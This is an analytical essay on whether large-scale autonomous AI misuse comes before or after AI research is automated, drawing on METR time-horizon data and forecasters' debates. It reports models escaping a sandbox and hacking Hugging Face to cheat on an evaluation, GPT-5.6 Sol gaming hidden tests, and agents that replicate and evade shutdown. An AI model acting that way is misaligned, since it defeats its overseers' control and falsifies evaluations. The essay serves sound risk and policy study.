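# Do dangerous autonomous misuse capabilities arrive only after AI research is automated?

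## Research automation, autonomous misuse and warning shots defined

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of improving AI, from helping with single tasks to running the whole process without human researchers. Autonomous misuse means harm in which a person sets a malicious goal and AI agents plan and carry out most of the operation. Some AI forecasters think the two depend on the same abilities, so agents that could run an influence campaign for months, manipulate a market or carry out a large cyberattack from start to finish could also do AI research. They suspect that a single missing ability holds back both. If they are right, AI companies may automate their research before the public has seen a large operation of this kind.

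Whether dangerous misuse comes before or after automated research affects when governments should regulate. A government that waits for visible misuse before it acts is assuming that misuse comes first. Waiting can be reasonable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Some governments may also have little choice. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, it may be possible to discuss pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight only after a concrete incident. But if automated research comes first, governments would get the evidence late and have less time to use it. Institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to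 it, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could leave them even less prepared.

Such a government is waiting for a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger early enough for people to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favours an immediate halt to frontier AI development, counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows, and concludes that a successful one may never occur.

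### Agents and time horizons

Bengio and colleagues define AI agents as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". Most consist of a language model and a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. When a program is broken, a chatbot suggests a fix for a person to try, while an agent edits the program, runs it, reads the error message and edits again.

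The usual measure for agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The nonprofit evaluator METR introduced the measure and describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted rate is 50%.

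The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers METR fits for each agent. The 50% horizon is $h_{50} = e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is $h_{50} \cdot 4^{-1/b}$, so with $b = 1$ it is a quarter as long. Both figures come from the same two numbers, which is why METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, cautions against treating the 80% horizon as a fully independent estimate.

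A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking.

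Fithian (2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that a tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam says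 he thinks the benchmark figures are badly misleading about real work. In his comparison, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

The size of a misuse operation is a poor guide to the time horizon it requires, because METR counts work as long only if it can't be split into parts that people could do side by side. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task by this definition, but debugging a system in which every fix exposes a new fault can be a long one. Sending a million scam messages is a short task done a million times. Steering a campaign for three months is a long task, because each week's moves depend on how people and platforms reacted to the previous week's.

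### Stages of research automation

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can automate any of these parts. At the first stage of automation, AI helps with individual tasks, such as listing hypotheses or writing code. At the next, it does most of the tasks while people choose the direction and catch mistakes, and the last stage is full automation.

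In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined full automation of AI research on the blog Planned Obsolescence. By her definition, AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary". She pictures a few people setting broad goals, each worth several years of human work, for teams of thousands of agents that run the experiments themselves.

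The share of tasks that AI can do can be a very misleading measure of how close research is to full automation. Cotra's later post on Planned Obsolescence uses farming as an example. Machines do an enormous share of the work on a modern farm, but without people the harvest would be zero, because tractors and combine harvesters don't run the farm by themselves. Similarly, agents could write nearly all the code at an AI company, and its research could still stall within weeks of the last researcher leaving.

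Cotra defines three milestones in the automation of AI research. Adequacy is the point at which AI could make some progress without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people would. At supremacy, research would go faster without the people. Full automation, as she uses the term, is somewhat beyond parity.

These points are all hard to observe, since no company will dismiss its researchers as a test. Cotra expects that nobody will be able to tell when adequacy in particular is reached, because nobody would hand research over to agents that could barely do it. Outsiders have to infer the stage from benchmarks, staff surveys and what companies disclose.

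The answer also depends on which stage counts as automation. Suppose AI agents run a serious influence campaign while AI writes most of the code at the leading companies but people still decide what to try. That misuse would come after automation in the weak sense but before automation in Cotra's sense. A government that is waiting to act should worry about Cotra's sense, because she expects parity to add the equivalent of millions of researchers, where there are now thousands, and supremacy to follow within about a year.

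### Assisted, autonomous and large-scale misuse

In assisted misuse, a person makes the main decisions and AI speeds up or improves parts of the work. In autonomous misuse, the person supplies the goal, and agents do most of the planning and most of the execution. The forecasters have in mind large-scale autonomous misuse, which agents sustain for weeks or across many targets, with effects comparable to those of a well-organised criminal group or state unit.

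Using a chatbot to write scam emails is assisted misuse because the scammer picks the victims, sends the messages and collects the money. It remains assisted misuse even if the emails are better written and reach more people.

If a criminal tells an agent to break into a single server and it does so unaided, that is autonomous misuse, though not on a large scale. The break-in may still be an important sign of what agents can do.

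A hundred agents running an influence campaign for months would count as large-scale autonomous misuse only if the campaign also met the requirement about effects. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in August 2026, observes that AI can generate propaganda at scale, but that political influence also takes an audience and a presence on the platforms. If nobody reads the agents' posts, the campaign doesn't meet the requirement, even though it is long and autonomous.

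The hardest cases to classify are those where a person makes a few decisions and agents do nearly everything else. Such an operation is autonomous if judged by share of labour. But if the person's decisions are the ones that matter, such as whom to attack and when to stop, it starts to look like assisted misuse carried out very quickly. No definition removes this problem, so it helps to know what the people involved in a real incident decided.

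The remaining case is a novice who asks a chatbot for laboratory help with a dangerous pathogen. This is assisted misuse, since the novice has to do the physical work, and the argument about autonomous agents does not cover it. The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers off. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within chance. With so few finishers, the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit, and a later pooled analysis put the gain on a typical task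 at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Those models are now over a year old, so the result may not hold for current ones. An AI-assisted outbreak could come before full automation even if the forecasters are right about agents.

### When nobody intended the harm

Misuse requires a person who intends the harm. Agents can also do damage that nobody asked for, as they did in the largest known case so far. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills, models had escaped their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had not intended this attack, which gave the models information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

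CSIS distinguishes what a model can do from whether it behaves as its developers and users intended. A model that helps a criminal is dangerous even though it does what its user wants, while the agents in the OpenAI evaluation were dangerous and didn't do what their users wanted.

Under the definitions above, the Hugging Face break-in was not misuse. It is still evidence about capability, because agents that can do this for their own reasons can presumably do it on instruction. It could also serve as a warning shot. Large-scale autonomous misuse could therefore come late and still be preceded by a warning.

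### Plausible, shown in tests, observed in use

People who disagree about whether AI "can" run a harmful operation are often talking about different kinds of evidence. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three of them. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing even once. Testers usually investigate this by red-teaming, in which they act as malicious users. Performance is how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does it, compared with the tools a bad actor already has. Observed use is whether people are actually using AI this way.

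Testers often assess an agent's ability to carry out cyberattacks on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where it attempts a whole attack. One success in ten attempts makes such attacks plausible. Success on nearly every attempt, for less than a skilled team would charge, is strong evidence of performance. These tests don't involve criminals, real victims or defenders who fight back.

Each kind of evidence has a weakness. A failed red-teaming exercise may only mean that nobody found the right prompt or supplied the right tools. Performance tests only approximate real-world use, and ethics limits how realistic they can be, since researchers may not equip a propaganda agency to see what it does. Secrecy limits evidence from observed use, which can also differ from what experts expect. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared public encryption code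 would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

The question of order involves three separate dates: when a capability exists, when malicious people can use it, and when somebody notices the harm and acts on it. Plausibility and performance tests are evidence about the first. The access lag is the time between a capability existing inside an AI company and malicious actors being able to use it. A company can keep its best model to itself or offer it only through a service that it monitors. It has much less control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The company can't recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

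Observed use requires that the capability exists, that someone malicious gets access to it and wants to use it, and that an investigator finds out. A year without any known large-scale autonomous misuse could therefore mean that agents can't do it, that they can but companies have kept the models internal, or that an operation is already running undetected.

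## The argument that misuse comes late

The argument has four premises:

1. Large-scale autonomous misuse needs agents that can work for weeks or months, make few serious mistakes, and change their plans when something goes wrong.
2. The lack of such agents is also what holds back AI research automation.
3. AI companies will have these agents before malicious people do, and will use them on AI research first.
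4. Once AI has automated research, AI progress will be fast.

The conclusion is that misuse will give the public little or no early warning. A company that trained an agent able to run an influence campaign for three months would first use it internally to improve AI. By the time a criminal group could use an equally good agent, the company would have much stronger ones.

Criminals and AI researchers may need the same thing from an agent, because both have to deal with problems nobody could list in advance. If a social media platform bans half of a campaign's accounts in the fifth week, the agents running it have to work out what gave them away and rebuild without repeating the mistake. A research agent whose training run goes worse than expected has to work out whether the idea is bad or the code has a bug, and whether the run is worth another week. Whether agents that are good at one of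 these tasks are also good at the other is an empirical question.

### Three meanings of "late"

"Late" can mean three things here, and they don't all need the same premises.

The most modest claim is that large-scale autonomous misuse and automated research become possible at about the same time. It requires only the two premises about agency and the assumption that both kinds of work need roughly the same amount of agency. It doesn't depend on who has the agents or how fast AI improves afterwards.

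A bolder claim is that large-scale autonomous misuse happens only after AI has automated research. The premises about agency imply only that the two become possible at the same time, so this claim also relies on the companies' head start. The speed of later progress is still irrelevant. This claim is the easiest to refute, because a single large operation run by agents before full automation would disprove it.

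The claim that misuse comes too late to act on matters most to governments. It depends on fast progress after automation, because if progress stayed slow, a warning from misuse a year after automation would still be useful. The claim also requires some reason to expect that warning around the time of automation or later. One reason could be that misuse and automated research both require AI that can act autonomously for long periods. Another could be a long delay before criminals can use good models, in which case the argument doesn't need the premises about agency. If governments took a year to respond, even misuse a few months before automation could come too late.

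### Where the premises come from

Several people have defended parts of this argument. None of those quoted below combines all four premises into an argument about misuse, and some were writing about the economy or AI takeover.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* comes closest to arguing that automated research and misuse depend on the same ability, though its subject is jobs. It argues that most of a researcher's tasks require not only reasoning but also agency, the ability to handle images and other kinds of input, and coherence over long stretches of work. By the time AI can do the whole job, according to the essay, it will be able to do most other jobs too. Running a fraud operation is largely office work, so it would probably be among them. The essay's conclusion is less helpful to the late-misuse argument, because Epoch AI expects broad deployment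 to create much more economic value than automating research alone, and a company that believed this would have a strong reason to sell its agents early.

The premise that companies will use their agents for research first has more direct support. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their models internally, expects companies to find it increasingly effective to apply capable systems to their own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that "the actual plan is to automate the AI research first" so that the companies can go faster. Both statements are about what companies will do with their agents, so they leave open what AI capabilities malicious people will have in the meantime.

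Chan and colleagues describe the usual explanation for fast progress, a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that make AI more capable, and the more capable AI finds further improvements. Many copies can work in parallel around the clock, as long as there are computers to run them. Chan and colleagues add that evidence for this is limited and that a shortage of computing power, or difficulty fitting AI into existing work, could dampen the effect.

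They also point out that faster progress could bring destructive capabilities sooner, possibly before the defences against them. Amazon's safety framework, which *Unmitigated* (2026) quotes in a review of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, has a similar passage about automated research speeding up the development of models with dangerous weapons and hacking abilities. So misuse might also come late because automated research is what produces the dangerous models, in which case the two wouldn't need to share a bottleneck. But this doesn't rule out human researchers producing such models earlier.

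Cotra has come closest to making the whole argument. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that a company could use a good enough research agent to speed up internally, and that "other capabilities and therefore other risks" might then arrive much faster than people had expected. Progress that would have taken ten years or more might take a year or two, or even six months. She thought it extremely important how good AI would be at everything other than AI research at that point, and said that AI systems might not yet be very dangerous. Automated research could therefore come before dangerous misuse, but Cotra was describing a possibility. She also expects weaker and narrower AI to spread widely and change the world a good deal before AI outperforms the best human experts at all computer work.

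### Cotra and Narayanan on early warning

In April 2025 the magazine Asterisk published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change the world gradually, much as electricity did. The two disagreed mostly about how much warning there would be.

Cotra's main worry was that AI's effects on the real world would be "really back-loaded" because companies were applying it almost exclusively to further research. They would make enough money to keep going, but wouldn't bother to build a great personal assistant, for example, because that would be much easier after the research had succeeded. She thought there was a good chance this would happen within a few years, too quickly for a robust policy response. People outside the companies would then feel the change more suddenly than people inside.

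Cotra also suggested why the change might be sudden. Narayanan thought the gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably would most likely take a long time to close. Cotra suspected that agents were unreliable because they lacked one or two abilities, in particular noticing and correcting their own mistakes and learning from only a few examples. If AI reached human level at those, many reliability problems might go away together. This is close to the idea of a shared bottleneck, which Cotra applied to messy real-world work in general. The abilities that worried her most were surviving in the wild, making money and avoiding shutdown.

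But Cotra thought illegitimate and harmful uses might be among the first places where AI had explosive consequences, because regulation and people's preferences hold back helpful uses and don't hold back harmful ones in the same way. She was comparing harmful and helpful uses out in the world, so her view is compatible with misuse coming either before or after automated research.

Narayanan predicted that whatever happened inside AI companies, the impact on everyone else would be gradual. Agents learn to handle unusual cases by failing at real tasks in real organisations, which takes time, and people are reluctant to be the ones affected by those failures. This learning is slower where errors do more harm, which is why he found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that do the shopping. He thought progress would be continuous by default, and that people could help keep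 it so by measuring the right things. If there was no early warning, he thought the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured the right things enough.

He was also wary of safety measures that keep a danger away entirely until they fail. If weak models spread first, society can build up an "immune system" against small versions of a problem, but it gets no such practice if the first model to spread is very strong.

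It's unclear whether the speed limit makes misuse more likely to come before or after automated research. If agents have to learn from real tasks, then criminals' agents do too, and their early attempts will be clumsy enough for investigators to catch some of them, which would provide the sort of warning Cotra fears will be missing. But the same reasoning could mean that research is automated first. An AI company can run huge numbers of coding tasks and small experiments on its own computers, where failure does little harm, while nobody can properly rehearse a three-month influence campaign without a real platform and real readers. However, criminals may not mind errors very much, since other people bear most of the harm.

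Narayanan also argued that running a company successfully requires an edge over other companies, and that an AI has no edge if everybody else has a copy of it. He was talking about business, but manipulating a market or an election is also competitive. As agents get better, so do the ones that trading firms and platforms use to defend themselves, so the level of ability that large-scale misuse requires may keep rising.

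Cotra asked Narayanan what would happen if a trial suddenly showed that AI could talk high school students through making smallpox. He hoped that earlier tests would have given warning, and he preferred to control things like the materials needed for synthesis. But he could see a case for some version of a pause if the evidence was good enough and a pause would really keep the capability from attackers. So even a sceptic could treat a test result as a warning, without waiting for an attack.

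Cotra and Narayanan agreed on transparency. Cotra asked him to imagine seeing inside AI companies and finding that AI systems had reached the level of team leads, handled procurement and moved significant amounts of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He strongly supported making such information available, and thought this a much lighter intervention than restricting open-weight models.

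In November 2025, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two groups agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and they wanted information about capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly. They disagreed about what automated research would lead to. Kokotajlo's group expected an explosion of capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought a lack of real-world data, among other things, could hold it back.

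Both groups also expected that when AI automates one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research as a whole speeds up, but not dramatically. This narrows the premise about fast progress, because even the people who expect an explosion don't expect it from AI that writes most of the code.

### Ngo and Greenblatt on agents that copy themselves

An older debate concerned agents that nobody controls. Autonomous replication is an agent's ability to copy itself to new computers and earn the money to pay for them. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a 2024 forum post, called it a probable point of no return. The post argued that if a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, costs a dollar an hour to rent, an agent that can steadily earn a dollar an hour can keep itself running, and one that earns more can pay for copies. Once people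 could download a model that did this and also adapted to avoid being shut down, it would be too late to get rid of it. The post's main uncertainty was whether convincing warning shots would come first.

In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was "just not a very compelling threat model". He argued that such agents would live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew big enough to spend large sums of money, they would have to fool the police too. Ngo was much more concerned about the millions of AI systems that people would be deploying on purpose at the same time, some of them to do AI research.

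He said the attention to replication came from a misunderstanding. Evaluators had introduced replication mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, but people had come to treat it as a danger in its own right.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that replication wasn't that compelling as a threat by itself, but he thought showing that an AI *couldn't* replicate was a natural way to rule out most of the relatively direct dangers. He also worried that if the world tried to slow AI development down, rogue agents might keep improving themselves. He guessed that powerful AIs in the wild could make a serious attempt at a slowdown about 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate on a big slowdown could also throttle the rogue agents. Greenblatt accepted that this would reduce the risk but didn't think it would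 remove it.

Ngo and Greenblatt ended up fairly close on using replication as a proxy, but differed on how cautious a proxy it was. Ngo called it "quite a low bar", because most people could manage tasks like buying computing power, while the threats he found plausible involved hacking at expert level or beyond. Greenblatt guessed that replicating would take the skills of a decent software engineer, and Ngo conceded that this was probably right. But he still expected a significant gap between an agent that could replicate and one that could carry out the more serious threats.

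Neither of them was discussing criminals, but some of this carries over. A criminal group, too, has to hide and has much less computing power than an AI company. If expert hacking does come well after basic self-sufficiency, self-sufficient agents could exist for some time before large cyberattacks are possible.

In other ways, misuse is easier than replication. A person can open the bank account, rent the servers and step in when the agent gets stuck, and the agent doesn't have to hide its plans from the person running it. So an agent that fails a replication test might still be able to run most of a criminal operation. Companies haven't always distinguished the two. Google's 2024 safety framework, which *Unmitigated* also quotes, said an AI that could acquire resources and sustain copies of itself would pose large risks "if misused".

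### Calculating the warning time

The disagreements above are partly about dates, and a simple formula shows how the dates combine. Let $R$ be the date when AI research is automated and $M$ the date when the capability for large-scale autonomous misuse first exists. Let $L$ be the access lag, and $P$ the time malicious people need to prepare an operation once they have access. The warning time is

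$$W = R - (M + L + P)$$

If $W$ is positive, misuse appears before automated research. If it is negative, misuse appears afterwards.

This example uses invented figures. The best agents have a time horizon of 40 hours, which doubles every 4 months. Research automation needs a horizon of 640 hours, or four doublings, so it arrives in month 16. Misuse needs 160 hours, or two doublings, so the capability exists in month 8. If attackers get access 6 months later and need 3 months to prepare, misuse appears in month 17, a month after research automation. If the access lag is 3 months and preparation takes 1 month, misuse appears in month 12, which gives four months of warning before research automation.

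If $d$ is the doubling time and $H_R$ and $H_M$ are the horizons that research and misuse need, the formula becomes

$$W = d \log_2\!\left(\frac{H_R}{H_M}\right) - L - P$$

The starting horizon cancels out. In the example, the first term is 8 months, so misuse comes first only if access and preparation together take less than 8 months.

Late misuse therefore doesn't require a shared bottleneck, since in the example misuse needs only a quarter of the horizon that research needs and still comes second with the longer lags. A shared bottleneck also doesn't guarantee late misuse. Suppose agents can do neither job until month 8 because they can't recover from their own mistakes. Once they can, misuse becomes possible immediately, but research also needs better judgment about which ideas to try, which takes until month 16. These are the same dates as before, so with the shorter lags misuse again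 comes four months before automated research.

Small changes in the assumptions make a big difference:

| Assumptions | Research automated | Misuse appears | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lags of 6 and 3 months | Month 16 | Month 17 | −1 month |
| Lags of 3 and 1 months | Month 16 | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Lags of 3 and 1, horizon doubles every 2 months | Month 8 | Month 8 | 0 months |
| Lags of 3 and 1, misuse needs 80% success | Month 16 | Month 20 | −4 months |
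| Lags of 3 and 1, misuse needs only 20% success | Month 16 | Month 4 | 12 months |

Faster progress shortens the warning because the two capabilities arrive closer together, while criminals may take just as long as before to get access and prepare. The length of the warning is hard to forecast. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a few weeks later. An error of that kind could easily eliminate a four-month warning.

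The last two rows depend on how reliable an agent has to be. They use METR's curve with $b = 1$, where the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 20% horizon is four times the 50% horizon. If an operation takes 160 hours of connected work and has to succeed four times out of five, the agent needs a 50% horizon of 640 hours, the same as for research. An attacker with hundreds of possible targets might accept one success in five, which requires a 50% horizon of only 40 hours. The agents already have that in month 0. So the argument depends heavily on the premise that misuse needs *reliable* agency, which is probably much truer of a single campaign that must avoid exposure than of attacks on many separate companies.

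The formula gives the date when misuse appears, but people still have to notice it and respond. If misuse appears in month 12, investigators need two months to understand it, and a government needs six more to act, the response comes in month 20, four months after research automation. If progress continued at its old pace, those four months would hardly matter. But if ten years of progress took one or two years, as Cotra thinks it might, they would contain 20 to 40 months of progress at the old pace.

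## Whether one ability limits both research and misuse

The first two premises of the late-misuse argument are that large-scale misuse requires agents that can work reliably for weeks, and that AI research can't be automated until the same agents exist. These premises fit a single long campaign much better than a crime that agents can commit a thousand times against different victims.

### What each kind of work demands

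| Demand | AI research | Attacks on many targets | One long campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Weeks for a typical project | Hours or days per target | Months |
| Correcting mistakes | Important, but an agent can go back to a saved version | Often unnecessary, since it can move on to the next target | Essential, and some mistakes are permanent |
| Coordinating agents | Agents share results and limited computing power | Very little | Accounts must fit one plan without looking coordinated |
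| Feedback | Fast for code, slow for ideas | Fast, because the money arrives or it doesn't | Slow and hard to interpret |
| Cost of failure | Wasted computing time | Usually one lost target | Possible exposure of everything |
| Opponents | None | Defenders who fix weaknesses over weeks | Platforms and investigators who respond during the operation |

AI research and a long misuse campaign both require an agent to notice when its plan has stopped working, but mistakes are harder to undo in a campaign. A research agent that breaks its code can restore an earlier copy. If a campaign agent accidentally reveals that twenty accounts have the same owner, it can't take that back, and investigators can use the link to look for the owner's other accounts. A long campaign may therefore need more reliable agents than research does, which would delay misuse even if no single ability limited both. However,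 misuse is easier in one respect, because a criminal can reuse a trick that worked on somebody else, while research needs new ideas.

Opponents who adapt also matter more in a long operation. If a company takes three weeks to fix a weakness, the fix comes too late to affect agents that break in and leave in an afternoon. During a three-month campaign, the company can respond several times, and the agents have to deal with each response.

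### How mistakes add up

Suppose an operation has $n$ steps, an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the whole operation. The chance of success is

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 200-step operation about 13% of the time. An agent that is 99.9% reliable completes the same operation about 82% of the time, but it completes a 2,000-step operation only about 14% of the time.

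An attacker with 1,000 independent targets can use the less reliable agent and still succeed against about 134 of them. The more reliable agent would succeed against about 819, roughly six times as many. An attacker running a single campaign would probably fail with the less reliable agent and probably succeed with the other.

Real agents also repair some of their mistakes. An agent that makes mistakes in one step out of a hundred, but catches nine out of ten in time, does as well as an agent that makes one in a thousand. If Cotra is right that agents mainly lack this ability to catch their own mistakes, a single improvement could take both long campaigns and long research projects from mostly failing to mostly working. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) provides some evidence for this view. It found that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions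 together than with the skills that single steps require.

The calculation for the attacker assumes that the thousand attempts are independent, in which case the number of successes would fall between 113 and 155 about 95% of the time. But the attempts wouldn't be independent. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks suggest that success depends heavily on the task, not only on luck. If the targets differ, the agent will break into the weak ones and keep failing at the strong ones, which suits a criminal who doesn't care who the victims are. If all the targets run the same well-defended software, a thousand attempts may produce nothing. Victims who warn each other also make the attempts less independent.

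Long campaigns need a level of reliability that nobody has measured well. METR doesn't report the horizon at 99% success because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. On METR's curve with $b = 1$, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 24 minutes. The curve is little more than a guess that far from the data, but the gap between the two horizons is probably large.

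### Whether research can retry too

Unreliable agents can also be useful for research if the experiments are cheap and the results are easy to check. An agent with a 13% chance of completing an experiment has about a 90% chance of completing it at least once in 16 attempts. If the aim is to make a piece of code run faster, a company can time all 16 versions and keep the fastest.

Cost limits how far repeated attempts can help. If an experiment costs \$500, 16 attempts cost \$8,000, a small sum for an AI company, while 16 attempts at a \$10 million training run cost \$160 million. These prices are invented, but researchers do have to test many ideas at small scale and then decide which deserve an expensive run, and they can't decide by trying every idea at full scale.

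The other limit is how well anyone can judge the results. Of 1,000 experiments by the 99% agent, 134 are sound and 866 are flawed. If the company's checks let through one flawed result in five, it accepts 173 flawed results along with the 134 sound ones. More than half of the accepted results are then flawed, and later experiments build on them.

Agents can make this worse by cheating on the checks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. A company that relied on automatic scores to pick its best experiments would have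 the same problem.

Stealing money is easier than managing research because a thief can easily see whether the money has arrived. Retries therefore help a great deal with mass fraud, and they also help with research that takes few resources and is easy to check. They help much less with choosing a research direction or running a single long campaign. The premise that misuse needs agents that stay reliable over long periods is mostly wrong for attacks on many targets.

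### The general factor in benchmark scores

The other premise, that the same missing ability holds back AI research, is partly a statistical question. If models that are better at one thing are nearly always better at everything else, research and misuse are more likely to become possible together.

Models tend to improve at many kinds of tasks together. Epoch AI used rank correlations to compare how different benchmarks rank the same models. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and not much lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different kinds.

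Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This first component captured about half of the variance. The benchmarks with the largest weights included science questions, maths, coding and games, and these weights were all positive and similar in size. Epoch AI interprets the component as general capability.

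Much of this correlation could come from progress over time. Among children aged four to sixteen, those with bigger feet read better because they are older. Epoch AI's data has the same problem, since some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. To judge which capability arrives first, it would be more useful to know whether models released in the same month are good at the same things. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks might disagree more about models from a narrow period.

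The number of factors also depends on the study. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses of language models, in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and Ilić found only one. The blog attributes the difference partly to using too narrow a range of tests.

Even a strong general factor could have two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability makes models better at everything, and developers can only increase that ability. In the contingent case, models have many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes a related distinction between how abilities correlate, which is what general intelligence describes in psychology, and how many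 abilities somebody has.

In the deep case, a company that trained its model only for research would also make it good at fraud and propaganda, even without intending to. In the contingent case, training for research would produce a good research agent, but the model would be good at running influence campaigns only if the company had also trained it on similar tasks.

Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent case in the second component of its analysis. Models that score high on this component are good at agentic tasks and worse at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because five of Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, while GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced maths. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI thinks developers' spending on specialised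 training data may be better evidence.

But the second component fits poorly with the idea of a shared bottleneck. The benchmarks that weigh most in it involve simulated office work, operating a desktop computer and building factories in a video game. These tasks are much closer to running an operation than exam questions are, yet they carry little weight in the general component. So even if one general ability explains half the variance in benchmark scores, it may not be the ability to act autonomously over long periods, which is what the late-misuse argument is about.

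### One factor, different dates

Suppose the deep case is true, a single score captures everything about a model, and that score rises by 10 points a year. Breaking into companies requires a score of 150, running an influence campaign requires 165, and fully automating AI research requires 180. Every benchmark would rank the models in the same order, but the influence campaign would become possible a year and a half after the break-ins, and full automation of AI research a year and a half after that.

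The order in which abilities arrive depends on their thresholds, which can't be inferred from a general factor. A general factor does make it less likely that one ability stays far behind the others for an unrelated reason. If the thresholds are close together, several dangerous abilities could arrive at nearly the same time, with little chance to observe one alone first.

It is also hard to tell from a benchmark score how close a model is to a threshold. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small rise in a score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Epoch AI's own index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, and a ten-point rise doesn't correspond to any fixed change in what a criminal or a research manager could do with a model.

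### Time horizons in different kinds of work

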